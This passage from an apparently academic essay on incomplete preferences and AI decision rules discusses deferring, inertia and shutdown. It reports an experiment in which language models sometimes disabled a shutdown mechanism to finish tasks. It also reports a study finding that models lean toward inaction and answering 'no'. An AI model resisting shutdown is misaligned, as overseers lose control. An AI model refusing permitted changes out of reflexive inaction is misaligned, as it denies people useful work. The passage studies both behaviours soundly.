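The move from (10, 4) to (7, 9) shows the difference. It is better at every weight below 5/8, which covers seven-eighths of the range from 1/3 to 2/3. An inert AI refuses because of the remaining eighth, even though the move loses at most a third of a unit there and gains up to 2⅓ elsewhere. An AI that needed approval from 80% of the range would accept.

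Requiring approval from 80% of the weightings would still prevent money pumps, as long as the range of weightings is fixed and convex and the AI counts every part of it equally. When a flat cut divides a convex shape, the side containing the centre of gravity has at least 36% of the volume. So if more than 64% of the range approves a move, the weighting at the centre of gravity approves it too. A money pump is impossible when one weighting approves every accepted move. Requiring unanimity therefore has to be justified in some other way, such as by fairness to the people who would lose.

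A percentage depends on how we measure the range. Instead of using w, we could describe the same weightings by the ratio of the first person's weight to the second's, which runs from ½ to 2. The move to (7, 9) is better whenever this ratio is below 5/3, which is only 78% of the range. The AI would therefore accept the move if it measured by w but refuse it if it measured by the ratio. Unanimity avoids this problem because "every weighting" means the same thing on both measures.

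### Acting, deferring and doing nothing

An AI that doesn't know whether people would approve of a change can ask them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that can carry out a new act, do nothing and keep the status quo, or defer to a person, who either allows the act or switches the assistant off. The assistant's payoff is the value of the result to that person, which the assistant must estimate from her past choices.

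Suppose the new act is equally likely to be worth 4 more than the status quo or 6 less. The expected value of acting is −1, and that of doing nothing is 0. Deferring to a person is worth 2 on average if she always picks the better option, and 0.5 if she picks the worse one 30% of the time. But if the assistant is certain that the act is worth 4 more, the expected value is 4 for acting and only 2.8 for deferring to someone with the same 30% error rate.

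Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person always picks what is better for her, and asking her has no drawbacks, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for an assistant that is certain about her values. In 1,000 simulations, assistants that learned a single best estimate of her values, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

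They then show that people can seem to make mistakes just because they had to rank options they can't compare. Suppose a person cares about two things. The status quo scores 10 on the first and 4 on the second, and the new act scores 7 and 9. When forced to choose, she gives the first thing a weight that varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 from one occasion to the next, so she picks the new act 62.5% of the time. If the act had scored 8 and 9, she would have picked it every time. To the assistant, she looks like someone who prefers the new act but answers wrongly three times out of eight. If the assistant is certain of its estimate, it goes ahead with the new act without asking her.

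Developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers, a procedure Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start". This claim goes further than their result, because an assistant that remains uncertain may still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes.

Their solution is to let people say that two options are incomparable. They also assume the inertia rule, under which the person keeps the status quo unless the new act is better. If she makes no mistakes, deferring to her is then never dominated, which is a weaker result than before. Suppose the assistant knows how both options score. If it defers or does nothing, she keeps (10, 4). If it acts, the result is (7, 9). Since these results are unranked, the theorem doesn't rule out deferring, doing nothing, or acting. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant takes no action in such cases, but this is an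 extra assumption, as inertia was in Bewley's theory.

Doing nothing and deferring have the same result here because the person can't rank the options either. The results can differ when the range of weights reflects only the assistant's ignorance. Suppose she has a settled weight of 0.55, but the assistant knows only that it is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the assistant does nothing, she keeps (10, 4). If it defers, she chooses (7, 9), which she prefers. So an AI that is about to refuse a change because of its own uncertainty should usually ask first, unless asking is more trouble than the answer is likely to be worth.

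Deferring is less helpful if the two scores measure the welfare of two different people. The first will probably want to keep (10, 4) and the second will probably want (7, 9), so whoever decides which of them to ask in effect makes the choice.

### Incomplete preferences without inertia

People also need to be able to switch an AI off. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have no preference about when people shut them down.

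The proposal depends on incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it makes $2 to an equally long run in which it makes $1. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between an early shutdown and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to an early shutdown. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. With incomplete preferences, it can lack a preference between an early shutdown and either long run. Thornley argues that such an agent won't give anything up to make one length of run more likely than another, so it will leave the button alone if interfering always requires a sacrifice.

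None of this requires inertia. Thornley would train agents to vary their choices by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose runs of the same length, so an agent that always stuck to one length would do badly. Inertia might even make shutdown harder. If an inert AI is already running, and running and shutting down are unranked, it keeps running when it has the choice.

### Language models that prefer not to act

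Some language models already lean towards inaction, though nobody gave them the inertia rule. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set harms and benefits against a moral rule, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did.

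A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Both biases reappeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

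The inertia rule gives the same advice however someone words the question, so it can't be a bias towards "no". Suppose someone asks a model whether to report a colleague, and then asks whether to keep quiet. If the model answers "no" both times, its advice depends on the wording.

A bias towards inaction resembles the inertia rule but differs from it. An inert chooser at (10, 4) always accepts (12, 6), because it is better at every weight, whereas a model that is reluctant to act may refuse it. Such a model may also fail to protect the status quo when that requires action. To test whether a model follows the inertia rule, researchers would have to independently vary which option is the status quo and which requires action, and check that the model accepts changes that are better at every weight.

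### When stopping is also an act

Suppose an AI balances a power grid for two towns, both at 10, when a major line fails. If the AI does nothing, the grid collapses and both towns fall to 2. It can prevent this by cutting off most of the first town, which leads to (3, 9), or most of the second, which leads to (9, 3). The towns can't stay at (10, 10), so the natural status quo is the result of doing nothing, (2, 2). Both cuts are better than that at every weight, so the inertia rule allows either.

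The weightings disagree about which town to cut off, so if the AI instead acted only when one option was unanimously better than all the others, it would do nothing and both towns would lose power. Even the correct rule doesn't determine which town to cut off. The operators could settle this beforehand, for example by having the towns take turns, so that the AI doesn't have to compare them in the few seconds available.

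For a system that is already running, such as the car on the winding road, the existing policy is usually a better status quo than inaction. The car can't defer to a passenger who is asleep. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people can safely switch off an aeroplane's autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over. They say that a system without such a person needs a fail-safe state. For a car, that might be parked at the side of the road, but the car would have to keep driving until it got there.

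The existing policy can also stop being safe. If a heatwave pushes electricity demand above anything in the records, there is too little data to justify a new policy, so the algorithm falls back on the old one, even though nobody has tried that one in such conditions either.

### When almost nothing gets approval

The more people a decision affects, the harder it is to avoid harming someone. Suppose a change gives 1 unit to each person who gains and takes 1 unit from each person who loses. How many people have to gain depends on how much more one person may count than another:

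| Most that one person may count relative to another | Share of people who must gain |
|---|---|
| the same | more than 50% |
| twice as much | more than 67% |
| three times as much | more than 75% |
| ten times as much | more than 91% |
| no limit | everyone |

An AI acting for a whole country could still do a good deal under the second row, but almost nothing under the last.

The table assumes that people agree on who gains and who loses. If they disagree about that too, for instance because some think a change is sacrilegious, each moral view added to the AI's list can only reduce the number of approved changes. Suppose each view approves 90% of changes, independently of the others. About 12% of changes would get unanimous approval from twenty views, and about 0.5% from fifty. Real moral views overlap, so the decline would be slower, but one very strict view could still block nearly every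 change.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on what the refusals prevent. Suppose an AI could make 1,000 changes a year, each worth 1 unit on average, and the rule blocks 800 of them. Suppose the rule also prevents a mistake that would otherwise happen with probability p and do C units of harm. The rule is worth having if pC is more than 800. If people can repair the mistake, so that it does only 500 units of harm, the rule is never worth having. If the mistake does 10 million units of permanent harm, the rule is worth having whenever p is above 1 in 12,500. This is only a rough guide, because it puts a single value on each outcome, and the rule is for cases where people can't agree on one.

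The rule also prevents only those mistakes that count as mistakes under at least one admissible weighting or plausible model. If all the models leave out the same danger, the rule may allow a catastrophe.

These figures are a reason to use the rule selectively. An AI could reroute electricity on its best estimate, because operators can reverse that within minutes, but it would need approval under every weighting before permanently closing a power station. Keeping the station open would require the same caution if that could also do permanent harm.
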